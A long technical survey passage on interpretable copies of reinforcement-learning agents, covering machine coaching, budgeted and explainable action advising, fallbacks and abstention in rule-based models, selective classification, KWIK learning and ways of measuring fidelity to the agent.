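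After 500 situations, a single leaf can add at most 0.07 percentage points to the expected abstention rate, because a common leaf has almost certainly come up already and a very rare one seldom comes up at all. An expected abstention rate of 1% would therefore require at least 14 rare leaves, which is possible for a tree grown on hundreds of examples.

But rare leaves can't explain all of the full-path learner's 4%. Once the coach has advised on a situation, the learner has a rule that applies to it, and none of the coaches ever removes a rule. After coaching, the learner should therefore not abstain on any of the 500 coaching situations. Yet full-path learners abstained on 3% of them on average. The median was zero, so the method worked as expected for most targets. The exceptions were again mostly in the groups with few flips or large batches, which averaged 10% and 11%, while no other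 group averaged above 2%.

One possible explanation is that all the examples from some targets had the same label. The tree would then have no tests, so its only path would have no conditions to turn into a rule. If the software couldn't handle advice of this kind, the learner would abstain on everything. The published results don't show whether this happened, but they suggest that leaves the coaching never reached account for only about one percentage point of the 4%. The rest seems to come from a few targets where coaching failed for another reason.

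### Beyond random rules and program coaches

The experiment was a favourable test. Target and learner were both lists of prioritised rules about the same 20 facts, so a perfect copy always existed. That usually isn't guaranteed when a small tree copies a large neural network. The examples contained no labelling mistakes, every situation specified all 20 facts, and the facts were independent. There were only two outcomes, whereas many agents choose among a dozen or more actions. The error bound still holds with more outcomes, but mistakes cancel less often, because a learner that disagrees with a mistaken coach may pick another wrong outcome.

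The experiment also had no human coach and no reinforcement-learning agent. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, relaxed a different restriction by giving the learner pictures instead of a list of facts. Each situation was a row of eight handwritten digits, where a 1 meant that a fact was true and a 2 meant that it was false. The system had to learn to recognise the digits and find the hidden rules at the same time. This resembles a design that Michael had outlined for ERCIM News, in which a neural network identifies the basic facts and coachable rules are used to reason about them.

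Thoma and colleagues used a version of the evolutionary coach. In each generation, it made copies of the system with a new or shortened rule, kept or reset the network's weights, trained every copy and selected one. The rules determined which combinations of facts could have led to the correct answer, so the network could learn without labels for the individual digits. Over 150 runs with 30 random targets, the median share of correct decisions reached about 99%.

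This is well above the 80% average from 2022, but the tasks were very different. Eight facts allow only 256 combinations, and each training set had 20,000 examples, so each combination appeared at least 78 times on average. In the earlier experiment, the coach had about one example for every 1,500 possible situations. The new test therefore mostly checked whether the system could apply its rules to unfamiliar handwriting, and was a much weaker test of how the rules handle new combinations of facts.

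Some runs also got stuck. When a rule required several facts to be true and none to be false, the network could learn to read every digit as a 1. The rule then applied to every input, and the system scored well if the rule's answer was the common one. A high score can therefore come from a sensible-looking rule and a network that ignores its input. Most stuck runs eventually recovered, though one was stuck from generation 3 to generation 21 and passed 99% only at generation 74.

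An ordinary neural network trained directly on the same pictures had a median accuracy above 98% and needed far less computing. Thoma and colleagues regard the extra computing as a trade-off for readable rules. It may be worthwhile in medicine or law, where they expect experts to inspect the rules, but they didn't test whether people could understand or correct the ones the system found. The targets were still random rules with two outcomes.

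Work with people has not yet shown how closely a coached learner would match the person giving the advice. Markos (2020), in *Application of the machine coaching paradigm on chess coaching*, developed a coaching protocol and interface for chess and presented feedback from professional players and chess coaches. Tsiraki's quiz study and the advice parser by Ioannou and Michael (2024) don't show how close the match would be either.

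A separate line of research on expert advice does use reinforcement-learning agents. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an expert recommends actions to an agent during training and can point out which facts about the state influenced the recommendation. The evaluation measured total reward and compared the agent's learned rules with a reference set from an outside oracle. This work is closer to reinforcement learning than anything in the coaching experiments, but the advice trains the agent itself, not a readable model that has to match an already trained network.

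## Advice on a budget, and advice with reasons

In *action advising*, a trained agent (the teacher) suggests actions to an agent that is still learning (the student). The student learns from its own rewards, and the advice helps it find good actions sooner. Although the student isn't meant to be a readable copy of the teacher, this research has tested how to ration advice in tasks where each action affects later states, which the coaching experiments didn't do.

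At each step, the teacher sees the student's state and may name the action it would take there. The student takes that action, collects the reward and updates its policy as usual, as if it had found the action by lucky exploration. The two agents need the same set of actions, but they can use different learning algorithms and describe the states differently.

The *advice budget* is the number of times the teacher may give advice. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) gives three reasons for having one. Human students have limited patience and attention, some settings restrict communication, and too much advice from a teacher very different from its student could hold the student back. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) treats teaching as a task with its own decisions. At every step, the teacher chooses between giving advice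 and staying silent, until the budget runs out and it can only stay silent.

### When to advise

Torrey and Taylor proposed four rules for spending the budget. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, added a fifth, which spaces the advice at fixed intervals. Three of the five rules depend on how important a state is:

I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

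Q is the teacher's action value, so I(s) is the difference in value between its best and worst actions. If the teacher always takes its best action, I(s) equals VIPER's weight. In the table, n is the budget and t is a threshold that the experimenter sets.

| Rule | When the teacher advises | What it has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Early | In the first n states | The student's current state |
| Fixed interval | In every m-th state until the budget runs out | The current state |
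| Importance | When I(s) ≥ t | The current state |
| Mistake correcting | When I(s) ≥ t and the student is about to choose a different action | The current state and the action the student intends to take |
| Predictive | When I(s) ≥ t and the teacher expects the student to choose a different action | The current state, and the student's past states and actions |

Suppose the delivery robot from the VIPER example makes 50 decisions before the crossing, 10 at the crossing and 40 after it, and its teacher has a budget of ten pieces of advice. Early advising uses all ten on the first open stretch, where a mistake loses 1. Advising on every tenth decision, starting with the first, puts one piece at the crossing and nine elsewhere. Importance advising with a threshold of 10 puts all ten at the crossing, where a mistake loses 20. If the robot already slows down for six of the ten decisions there,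 mistake correcting uses only four pieces and saves six for later trips.

Mistake correcting requires the student to announce each action before taking it, which Fachantidis and colleagues object is often unrealistic. Someone playing a video game, for example, can't be expected to declare every move in advance to a program that gives hints. Predictive advising avoids this problem by training a classifier on the student's last episode, but the student is hard to predict because its behaviour keeps changing as it learns and some of its actions are random exploration.

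### What good timing gained

Torrey and Taylor tested their rules in Pac-Man with a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice. One well-played game takes about twice that many steps, and students without a teacher needed 400 to 800 games to learn. They measured the area under the learning curve, which reflects both learning speed and final score. They averaged each curve over at least 30 students and switched off the advice during evaluation games, so the scores showed only what the students had learned.

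One type of student described the game with 16 simple features and could eventually average about 2,600 points. The other used seven carefully designed features and could reach 3,800. Early advising helped the first type a great deal but made no significant difference to the second. When teacher and student were the same type, importance advising did better than early advising, and mistake correcting did better still. Predictive advising matched mistake correcting for the 16-feature students, even though the classifier predicted only 79% of their actions correctly. When a seven-feature teacher advised a 16-feature student, the classifier's accuracy fell to 61%, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising.

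These comparisons favour the rules that use a threshold, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pairing and reported the best, while early advising had nothing to tune. A teacher with a single student can't repeat the whole course ten times to find the best threshold, and a bad one can slow the student's learning. In one of the later Pac-Man experiments by Taylor and colleagues, raising the threshold from 100 to 250 left the student learning almost as slowly as it would without a teacher, because so few states qualified for advice.

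The ranking of the advising rules was less clear in other tasks. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to escape a valley, importance advising and mistake correcting had only small advantages. Taylor and colleagues also tested a small StarCraft battle with an advice budget of 50. The student controls a soldier who loses any fight at close range and has to shoot the enemy from behind a barrier. With a good teacher, all the rules they tested beat learning alone, but only mistake correcting was significantly better than the others. Early, fixed-interval and importance advising were statistically indistinguishable.

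A poor teacher made fixed-interval advice much less effective, while early advising still worked fairly well. But students of the poor teacher settled on getting the soldier killed quickly, because every extra step carried a small penalty. This earned them higher scores than wandering around until time ran out, but made it harder for them to discover how to win.

A teacher can also give bad advice even when it plays excellently. Fachantidis and colleagues point out that the teacher's action values are correct only if the student keeps following the teacher's policy, but in practice the student gets one suggestion and then continues alone. In their example, a far-sighted teacher advises a player who thinks only about short-term survival. The suggested move may help only as the first step of a plan that the player doesn't know. Importance advising has the same weakness because it uses the same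 values to decide which states matter.

#### Choosing the moment or limiting the amount

More recent evidence suggests that careful timing may matter less than not giving too much advice. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) used small language models to advise agents in BabyAI, a grid world with simple written tasks. The system predicts what the language model might reply and requests advice only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of the call.

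In a task of walking to an object, agents that never asked a language model for advice had an average return of 0.093. Agents that asked at almost every step averaged 0.056, because the language model's mistakes kept overriding their improving policy. The selective system averaged 0.122 with about 75 calls over 60 episodes, compared with about 3,400 calls for constant advice. However, it did no better than a schedule that made the same number of calls as early as possible, since the difference of 0.010 was within the margin of error of 0.018. In a second task, the selective system did no better than never asking, but still made about 60 calls.

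Some methods time their advice by the student's uncertainty or failure. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* asks the expert about the state where the agent is most uncertain. *When and What to Teach* (2026) considers using its teacher only after an agent has failed a complete task on a website. The teacher then attempts the same task, and if it succeeds, both attempts become training data. Neither method needs the student to announce its actions, but the second can't prevent the agent's initial failure.

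### Sending the path with the action

A student can reuse advice about a single state only if it can recognise where else the advice applies. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) measured how rarely the same state recurs. A student that stored each piece of advice and applied it again only in an identical state reused advice an average of 18 times in CartPole, once in a similar pendulum task, and never with a simulated four-legged robot. Methods that matched similar states reused advice thousands of times. They often learned faster at first, but when the matching was too loose, the robot kept using advice that no longer suited it and its training failed to converge.

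A decision tree offers a more principled way to decide which states count as similar. Guo, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have the teacher send the tests that led to its decision along with the action. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a neural network as the teacher and distil it into a decision tree with VIPER.
2. Give the student an untrained policy and an empty tree.
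3. If the student's tree covers the current state, follow the stored action with a probability that falls as training goes on.
4. If the student doesn't use stored advice, the timing rule calls for advice and some budget remains, the teacher sends an action and its path through the teacher's tree. The student takes the action and adds the path to its own tree.
5. Otherwise, the student follows its own policy.
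6. After each batch of experience, update the student's policy by ordinary reinforcement learning and return to step 3.

To add a path, the student follows it through its own tree as long as the tests match, then attaches the rest. In the CartPole tree from the first section, one path leads to a left push if the pole is turning left and isn't leaning more than two degrees to the right. This one message covers every such state, because the path doesn't test the cart's position or speed. The path for a pole that is turning left but leaning further right begins with the same test, so the student only has to add one branch. Like the full-path coach's rules, the stored paths can't contradict each other because they all come from one tree.

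The falling probability in step 3 makes the student rely less on its teacher's advice over time. With an illustrative decay rate of 0.99 per round, the student would use applicable advice 37% of the time after 100 rounds and less than 1% of the time after 500. Guo and colleagues' published pseudocode reverses this comparison, apparently by mistake, so a student implemented as printed will rely on old advice more and more.

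The teacher can also withhold a path when its tree's prediction of the action is uncertain. The student then follows the advice once without storing it.

#### What the paths gained

Guo and colleagues tested the method with four timing rules: early, fixed interval, importance and mistake correcting. They compared each version with ordinary action advising under the same rule. The budgets were very different from task to task:

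| Task | Advice budget | Training episodes | Budget per episode | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 10 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 5 |
| Half-field football | 300 | 2,000 | 0.15 | 5 |
| Search and rescue, 4 rooms | 100,000 | 16,000 | 6.25 | 5 |
| Search and rescue, 14 rooms | 100,000 | 16,000 | 6.25 | 3 |

In the search-and-rescue tasks, an engineer clears rubble so that a medic can reach injured people. The team gets 10 points for each person it saves.

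Students that received paths generally reached the teacher's reward faster and varied less between runs. The Pac-Man result is striking because ten pieces of advice had to cover 10,000 games, although every game started from the same position, so the same few paths applied repeatedly.

In half-field football, where two attackers play together, the paths helped only slightly. Guo and colleagues suggest that the task was simple enough for ordinary advice to work well. The result was still disappointing, because this was the only task with continuous states. Exact states hardly ever recur there, so a reason that covers many states should have been especially useful.

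In the 14-room task, students with paths needed about 6,000 episodes to reach the teacher's reward. Learn to Teach, which trains the teacher by reinforcement learning to decide when to advise, needed nearly 12,000. This comparison is weak because the experimenters ran Learn to Teach only once, as it was about 100 times slower to run. Two of the three other methods, which stored advice for exact states, also reached the best reward, but more slowly than the students with paths. This is better evidence that the paths themselves helped, though Guo and colleagues made that comparison only in tasks with discrete states.

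Rewards dropped sharply for nearly all the students when the advice budget ran out. This suggests that the earlier rewards partly reflected the teacher's choices rather than what the students had learned. The students with paths tended to recover faster, probably because they could still use the stored advice.

#### Rejecting advice that doesn't fit

A path can also help students decide when to reject advice. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a teacher in a four-room building without rubble and had it advise students in one with rubble. The students rejected advice if the path used a feature that didn't exist in the new building, or if the current state contained a feature that the teacher had never trained with. They therefore ignored the teacher in rooms with rubble and followed their own policies.

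With all four timing rules, these students reached the best possible reward within 10,000 episodes. Students that trained from scratch did not do so consistently, and neither did copies of the teacher's network that continued training in the new building. The results were nearly as good when the teacher had only its tree and not its original network. In another test, students without a teacher reused their own trees in the building with rubble. Those that explored instead of following unsuitable stored advice did better at the start of training.

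These are good results, but the student checks only whether the features are familiar, so it can't verify that the advice is right. If the new building had the same features but the medic now had to visit each person twice, the old paths would pass the check but could still be wrong.

### A better student can be a worse copy

All these experiments measured success by return, or by how quickly return improved. None of them tested how often the student's final policy chose the same action as its teacher, and a student can earn a high return without doing so. In the 14-room building, for example, there were two people to save, and the teacher averaged 10 points, enough for only one. A student that learned to save both would be a clear success for action advising, but it would have to act differently from its teacher.

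The readable tree in explainable action advising is similarly easy to misunderstand, because it shows part of what the teacher recommended rather than how the finished student behaves. The student builds the tree from advice and trains a separate policy on reward. It uses the tree less and less, and by the end only the policy remains.

The tree that VIPER produces in step 1, before any teaching begins, is a better readable copy of the teacher than the student's version, which contains only the branches that came up in advice. The method does show that decision paths are useful to a program that receives them. Guo and colleagues left the question of whether they are useful to people for future work.

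### More from each message

Other researchers have tried to get more use from each piece of advice without sending reasons. In *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021), the teacher names only one action in each message, and the student has to work out where else it applies.

Their student collects 10,000 pieces of advice at the start of training, about 0.3% of its total steps. It then trains a second neural network to predict the advised action from the screen. To estimate how certain this network is, the student runs it 100 times with random parts switched off and checks how much the outputs vary. In half of the episodes, when the student would otherwise explore at random, it follows the network's prediction if the outputs vary little enough.

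The student reused advice about 67,000 times in the racing game Enduro, 73,000 times in Pong and 105,000 times in the road-crossing game Freeway, or roughly seven to ten times per original message. In Pong, the average final score was −2.8 without advice, 6.7 with early advising and 13.4 with reuse. In the other two games, reuse improved final scores only slightly over early advising, though the student learned clearly faster in Enduro. Each result is an average of only three runs.

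İlhan and colleagues also compared the reused advice with what the teacher would have advised. The two matched 54% of the time in Enduro, 68% in Pong and 85% in Freeway. The advice helped little in Freeway, where it was most accurate, while Enduro students learned faster with advice that was wrong almost half the time. Agreement with the teacher is evidently a poor guide to how much the student benefits. The percentages cover only the second network's advice in states where it was fairly certain, not the student's final policy.

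This method would have been a useful comparison for explainable action advising, because it generalises from actions alone. Guo and colleagues mention it but didn't include it in their experiments, so it is unclear how much the student gains from receiving a reason instead of guessing one. The path is at least easier to inspect, because a person can read which states it covers but can't read this from the second network's parameters.

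#### Advice about where to go

A message can also cover many steps by naming a destination. Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022), in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, let a coach send a single action, a direction, a point to head for, or a short instruction such as "Open the blue door". The student has to learn what such messages mean before they can save any effort, so training has two stages:

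1. The student practises following advice on simple tasks and earns rewards for doing what the coach says. Once it understands one kind of message, it can use that to learn another, such as learning instructions from examples in which it also received step-by-step directions.
2. The coach guides the student through a new task. A separate policy then learns to imitate the resulting behaviour without seeing the advice.

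Watkins and colleagues then test the second policy with no coach present. They measure the coach's input in *advice units*, counting each action, destination or reward the coach provides as one unit. In a set of mazes, the best kind of advice needed about an eighth as many units as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as many as reinforcement learning with frequent rewards. These figures include the units used in the first stage, spread over four test mazes. For a simulated four-legged robot, they expect that saving enough units to offset the first stage could take many more than the three tasks they tested.

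Counting advice in units assumes that a typed instruction and a single key press take the same effort, which Watkins and colleagues admit isn't realistic. They therefore ran a small trial with human coaches, all researchers at Berkeley. In BabyAI, 30 minutes of coaching gave slightly worse average results than 30 minutes of demonstrations, with only three runs of each. With the robot, where people couldn't give demonstrations, 30 minutes of coaching produced results similar to reinforcement learning with thousands more units of feedback. But the coached policies sometimes stopped improving, while ordinary reinforcement learning eventually solved the robot's mazes almost perfectly.

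The three methods reduce communication in different ways. With a decision path, the teacher doesn't have to repeat advice in states that pass the same tests. With imitation, the teacher doesn't have to answer again in similar situations, but some of the guesses are wrong. The coach can name a destination instead of specifying every step, but only after the student has learned how to get there. As in the coaching experiments, message counts leave out the preparation, which may include training a teacher, distilling it into a tree or teaching the student what the messages mean.

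### Language models as coaches

In 2026, researchers also began training language models with coaches that write advice in ordinary English. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) have one model criticise another's answer and turn the criticism into general guidance, such as using concrete details in travel writing. The student then learns to answer without the guidance as it would when shown it. On most of the writing and instruction tests, this worked better than rewarding the student with a score from 1 to 10. In *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) leave the student unchanged and train the coach instead, rewarding it when its advice leads to a correct answer. In a text game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes, a small model succeeded 7% of the time alone, 23% with an untrained coach, 37% after rereading its own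 first attempt and 65% with a trained coach. People can read the advice in both methods, but the student is still a large neural network, and reading the advice doesn't tell them how it reaches its decisions. Neither study measured how closely the student matched a target policy.

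## When the readable model has no answer

A list of rules may contain none that apply to the current situation. In the coaching experiments, this happened in 1% to 4% of new situations on average, and the experimenters recorded an abstention. But a model that controls a task like CartPole has to act, because the pole keeps falling while the model abstains. It therefore needs a *fallback*, which supplies an action whenever the model doesn't.

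### Gaps, refusals and requests for help

The simplest cause of abstention is a gap in the rules, as in the cart's list without R2. Even an easy situation can lack a rule, because nobody gave advice about it or the training method discarded the rule. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, extract rules from an agent's recorded runs and drop rare conditions. States that never came up in the recordings may have no rule either.

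A model that refuses has an answer but is designed to withhold it when its confidence is too low, as when a leaf of a tree contains 55 examples of "left" and 45 of "right". Someone has to set the confidence threshold, and it is easy to set it too high. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, extracted rules from agents trained on CartPole and on a swinging two-link arm called Acrobot. An early version of the extraction method accepted only high-confidence rules, and the resulting policies had no applicable rule in any state.

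When a learner asks for help, someone else makes the decision, and the answer can become training data. The learner may ask even when it has a rule for the situation, because it predicts that it will fail.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

*Selective classification* is the theory of classifiers that may decline to answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a classifier as a pair of functions. The first, f, gives a label for each input x. The second, g, gives the probability of answering at all. Then

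coverage = E[g(X)]

risk = E[loss(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / coverage

where E is the average over inputs X with correct labels Y. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0, the risk is the share of wrong answers among those given, or 1 minus the accuracy. A stricter g usually lowers both coverage and risk, so the same classifier can offer a whole range of compromises.

At one extreme, the learner never makes a mistake because it answers only when all the possible thresholds agree. Suppose the pole is leaning to the right, and the agent pushes left for small leans and right for larger ones. It pushed left at 1° and right at 3°, so its threshold could be anywhere between them. The learner therefore predicts left up to 1° and right from 3°, and abstains in between. If it then observes the agent push left at 2°, the gap shrinks by half.

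El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other strategy that guarantees zero error has higher coverage. When the learner chooses among a finite number of hypotheses, the share of inputs it refuses shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. With infinitely many hypotheses, there may be no useful guarantee. For linear classifiers, they constructed a case in which a learner must refuse every input to be sure of making no mistakes.

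These results hold only if the labels have no errors and the learner can represent the target exactly. When a small tree copies a large network, there may be no permitted tree that fits all the examples, or all the trees that fit may be wrong about the same new state.

### A limit on "I don't know"

Selective classification also assumes that inputs come from a fixed distribution, which a policy's own actions can change. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, removed this assumption. Their framework, known as KWIK after the paper's title, works as follows:

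1. The environment picks any input, including the worst possible one for the learner.
2. The learner gives an answer or replies "I don't know".
3. If it answers, it must be within ε of the truth. One worse answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
4. If it replies "I don't know", it observes the true answer, possibly with some noise.

The number of "I don't know" replies must stay below a bound, ideally polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem, so the learner can't meet the standard by abstaining forever.

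In one of their examples, a bar has a regular who starts fights and another who prevents them. A fight breaks out whenever the first is present without the second, and the owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two people are. With ten regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who just memorised outcomes might have to see them all. But there are only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The owner can make a prediction whenever all the remaining pairs lead to the same one, and otherwise say "I don't know" and watch what happens. Each "I don't know" evening rules out at least one pair, so the owner says it at most 89 times.

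A KWIK learner, which never guesses, may have to say "I don't know" far more often than a guessing learner would make mistakes. Suppose the target is a single conjunction, like the body of a rule, over n true-or-false facts. A learner that can guess "false" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) "I don't know" replies. With 20 facts, as in the coaching experiments, that is at most 21 mistakes against roughly a thousand abstentions. If mistakes do little harm and a coach corrects them, guessing is the better way to learn.

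The accuracy requirement again assumes that the learner can represent the target. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) call this assumption a major limitation and study a version of KWIK learning that relaxes it.

### What takes over

| Fallback | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The original agent | Always matches the target | Its decisions are unreadable, and it has to stay available |
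| A default action | Readable and immediate | May be wrong in most of the gaps |
| The learner's own neural policy | Can act anywhere and improve with training | Unreadable, and may differ from the target |
| A query to the coach | Can provide a rule that closes the gap | Takes the coach's time and may come too late |

Policies in *BASIL* (2025) are ordered lists of rules, and the last entry is a default action for when no other rule applies. Terra and colleagues instead find the known condition closest to the current state and use its action. This can work well if nearby states require similar actions, but it is risky near a boundary such as the edge of a road crossing.

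In explainable action advising, the student follows its own neural policy when no stored path applies. *BlendRL* (2024) also combines a neural policy with a readable one, and uses weighted rules to decide between them. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine and rescues divers, the rule for using the neural policy when an enemy is close has a weight of 0.98, and the rule for using the readable policy when the submarine is full of divers has a weight of 1. A person can see from these rules when the neural policy is likely to be in control, but can't read how it dodges the enemy.

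A human coach is a poor fallback for CartPole because the controller must choose its next push long before the coach could reply. Asking for help suits slower tasks, or tasks where the controller can safely stop and wait.

### How the fallback can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A covers 90% of cases and is right in 97% of them, while model B covers 99% and is right in 94%. Let c be the coverage, a the accuracy, and q the share of uncovered cases in which the fallback differs from the target. The total disagreement is

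c(1 − a) + (1 − c)q

Model A's own mistakes account for 0.90 × 3% = 2.7% of all cases, and model B's for 0.99 × 6% = 5.9%. The fallback determines the rest:

| Fallback | q | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original agent | 0% | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| A default action that is usually right | 20% | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| A coin toss between two actions | 50% | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| A random choice among four actions | 75% | 10.2% | 6.7% |

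Model A is better if the agent takes over, but model B is better if the fallback is a coin flip. They are equal when q is 36%. This calculation uses the same q for both models, though in practice A's larger gap might contain easier or harder cases than B's.

The first row of the table can also mislead on its own. With the original agent as the fallback, a model with no rules would have 0% disagreement, because the agent would make every decision. A low figure is impressive only if the readable part covers a large share of the cases.

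### Why coverage changes when the model acts

The calculation above also assumes that both models face the same cases whatever the fallback does. But in a sequential task, the fallback's action affects which state comes next.

Suppose an agent enters a gap in the copy's rules once every 100 steps and leaves it immediately. The rules then cover 99% of the states in the agent's recorded runs. If the copy's default action keeps it in the gap for ten steps each time, it will spend 10 of every 109 steps there, and coverage will fall to 91%. Terra and colleagues measure the uncovered share on recorded data, so their measurement would not show this drop.

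Coverage measured while the copy acts can instead be misleadingly high. A robot that drives into a corner and stays there could have almost perfect coverage if its rules include one for corners. Liu notes that coverage measured on a policy's own steps rises when the policy moves into the region where its rules apply, so Liu also measures coverage on a fixed grid of states. In CartPole, the rules from eight agents mentioned 193 of the grid's 256 cells, and a single agent's rules covered about 60% of those 193. In Acrobot, the eight agents' rules mentioned 608 of 4,096 cells, and a single agent's rules covered about 35% of those 608. The grid measure doesn't depend on where the policy goes, but it gives cells the policy hardly ever enters the same weight as cells it visits constantly. It is safer to report coverage on the agent's runs and on the copy's own runs, with the fallback switched on,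 alongside the return.

### Trees and rule lists with a black box behind them

Researchers have studied partly readable models mostly in ordinary classification. In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) place a short list of rules in front of a black box, which handles every case the rules don't cover. On two datasets, about employment and income, the rules could cover about 70% of cases with no loss of accuracy compared with the black box alone. On a third, about criminal reoffending, three rules covered 43% of cases, and the combination was more accurate on new data than the black box alone. Ferry and colleagues suggest that simple rules can prevent the system from overfitting.

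Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, do the same with trees. Each leaf either gives an answer or defers to the black box, so the path that a case follows also shows why the tree deferred. Their simplest method grows a tree in the usual way and then makes a leaf defer if

black box's error rate in the leaf + λ < error rate of the leaf's best answer

where λ is the price of an unreadable decision. If the leaf is wrong 20% of the time and the black box 10%, the leaf defers when λ is 5% but answers when λ is 15%.

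Across 15 datasets, this simple method did about as well as two others that took the black box into account while growing the tree. Its average accuracy was about 85% when the tree had to classify at least a quarter of the training cases and 84% when it had to classify three quarters. On photographs of 200 bird species, a tree using 112 features of the kind a birdwatcher might name classified 57% of cases. The combined system was as accurate as a standard model that applied a neural network to the same features.

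The method could be simpler for copying an agent. The agent is then both the target and the black box, so its error rate is zero by definition, and a leaf should defer whenever it disagrees with the agent in more than a share λ of its cases. A theorem by Schwartz and colleagues also becomes more useful, because it requires the black box to be about equally accurate everywhere, and an agent that serves as its own standard meets this condition exactly. For two possible answers, the theorem limits how much worse the simple method can be than the best tree with the same coverage. If the ordinary tree is the best of its size and disagrees with the agent in 5% of cases, the loss is at most 0.05 × (1 − 2 × 0.05), or 4.5 percentage points. The theorem compares trade-off curves that allow random mixing between trees. It also assumes a fixed distribution of states, so it doesn't cover the drift that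 occurs when the tree acts.

### Learners that ask for help

A tree without deferring leaves gives an answer in every state, so deciding when to ask for help requires another signal. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has a robot call a human when its state is unusual or its chance of success looks low. It detects unusual states by training several policies on different samples of the data and measuring how much their actions vary. A separate estimate of the chance of success identifies familiar but delicate moments, such as placing a ring over a peg. The user sets the share of states in which the robot may ask for help, and the program sets its thresholds so that only about that share of earlier states would have triggered a request.

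In a simulated ring-and-peg task with requests for help budgeted at 1% of time steps, the trained robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help and 20 of 20 with it. Removing either signal reduced unaided success to 49%. Unaided success was 57% when a human had decided when to intervene during training, and 24% with behavioural cloning. Part of the advantage may come from extra teaching, since successful training episodes included an average of 44 human actions, compared with 20 when the human decided when to intervene.

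Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, made a fairer comparison by keeping the number of expert actions equal. In a simulated drawer task, an expert took over at a fixed step and finished the job, and the robot then trained on the expert's actions. The robot's later success rate was 42% when the expert took over immediately and 78% when the expert waited until step 80. An early takeover uses many of the expert actions on things the robot can already do, while a late one may miss the part it needs to learn. Their method adjusts the timing automatically. The robot requests help sooner next time if the expert begins by undoing its last movement, and later if the expert does what the robot would have done anyway. The method gave the highest success rate after training in 13 of 15 combinations of task and robot model.

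Knowing when to ask is harder if the learner has never practised with the expert. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments. The agents had mastered their training tasks alone, then faced unfamiliar tasks on which they could ask an expert for help at a penalty. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a near-optimal policy that had trained with the expert on the new tasks. All three studies used neural policies as learners, so it remains to be tested whether a readable copy would ask at the right moments.

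## Measuring agreement with a reinforcement-learning agent

Fidelity is the share of tested states in which a copy picks the agent's action. If d is the distribution that the test states come from, then

fidelity = Pr[copy(s) = agent(s)], for s drawn from d

This definition does not specify d, and different choices can give very different results. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity as agreement "under a specified evaluation distribution", which can differ from the distribution of the copy's training data.

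### Whose states to test

Suppose a copy agrees with the agent in 99% of the states that the agent visits. After each mistake on the agent's usual route, the copy spends 100 steps in unfamiliar states, where it agrees with the agent only 60% of the time, and then returns. In its own runs, the copy spends about half its steps off the route, so its fidelity across those runs is about 80%. On an evenly spaced grid of states, 90% of which lie off the route, its fidelity is 64%.

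All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Agreement in the agent's states indicates how well the copy describes the agent's normal behaviour. Agreement in the copy's states indicates whether the copy would still act like the agent when in control, but measuring this requires an agent that can label new states. Agreement over a grid of states, like Liu's coverage measure, gives rare situations as much weight as common ones. Most studies use recorded states because they are the easiest to get. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, for example, tested its trees on 20,000 recorded decisions held out from training.

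Researchers can also weight the agent's states in different ways. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, copied agents into ordered lists of rules and weighted each state by how often and how early the agent reaches it:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

This matches how discounted return weights rewards. But with γ = 0.99, a copy that disagreed with the agent only after step 400 would lose less than two percentage points of fidelity, however badly the episode ended.

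### Near misses, costs and whole episodes

*Top-k agreement* is more lenient than fidelity. It counts a match if the copy's action is among the agent's k highest-ranked actions or, in another version, if the agent's action is among the copy's top k. It is useful when an agent has many similar actions, but k = 2 is meaningless in CartPole, which has only two actions. An agent's second-ranked action can also be disastrous, so the sets of near-optimal actions that Coppens and colleagues used are a safer way to be lenient.

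When actions are continuous, such as a force of any size, exact matches hardly ever occur. The usual measure is then the mean squared error between the agent's actions aᵢ and the copy's actions âᵢ in M states:

(1/M) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)²

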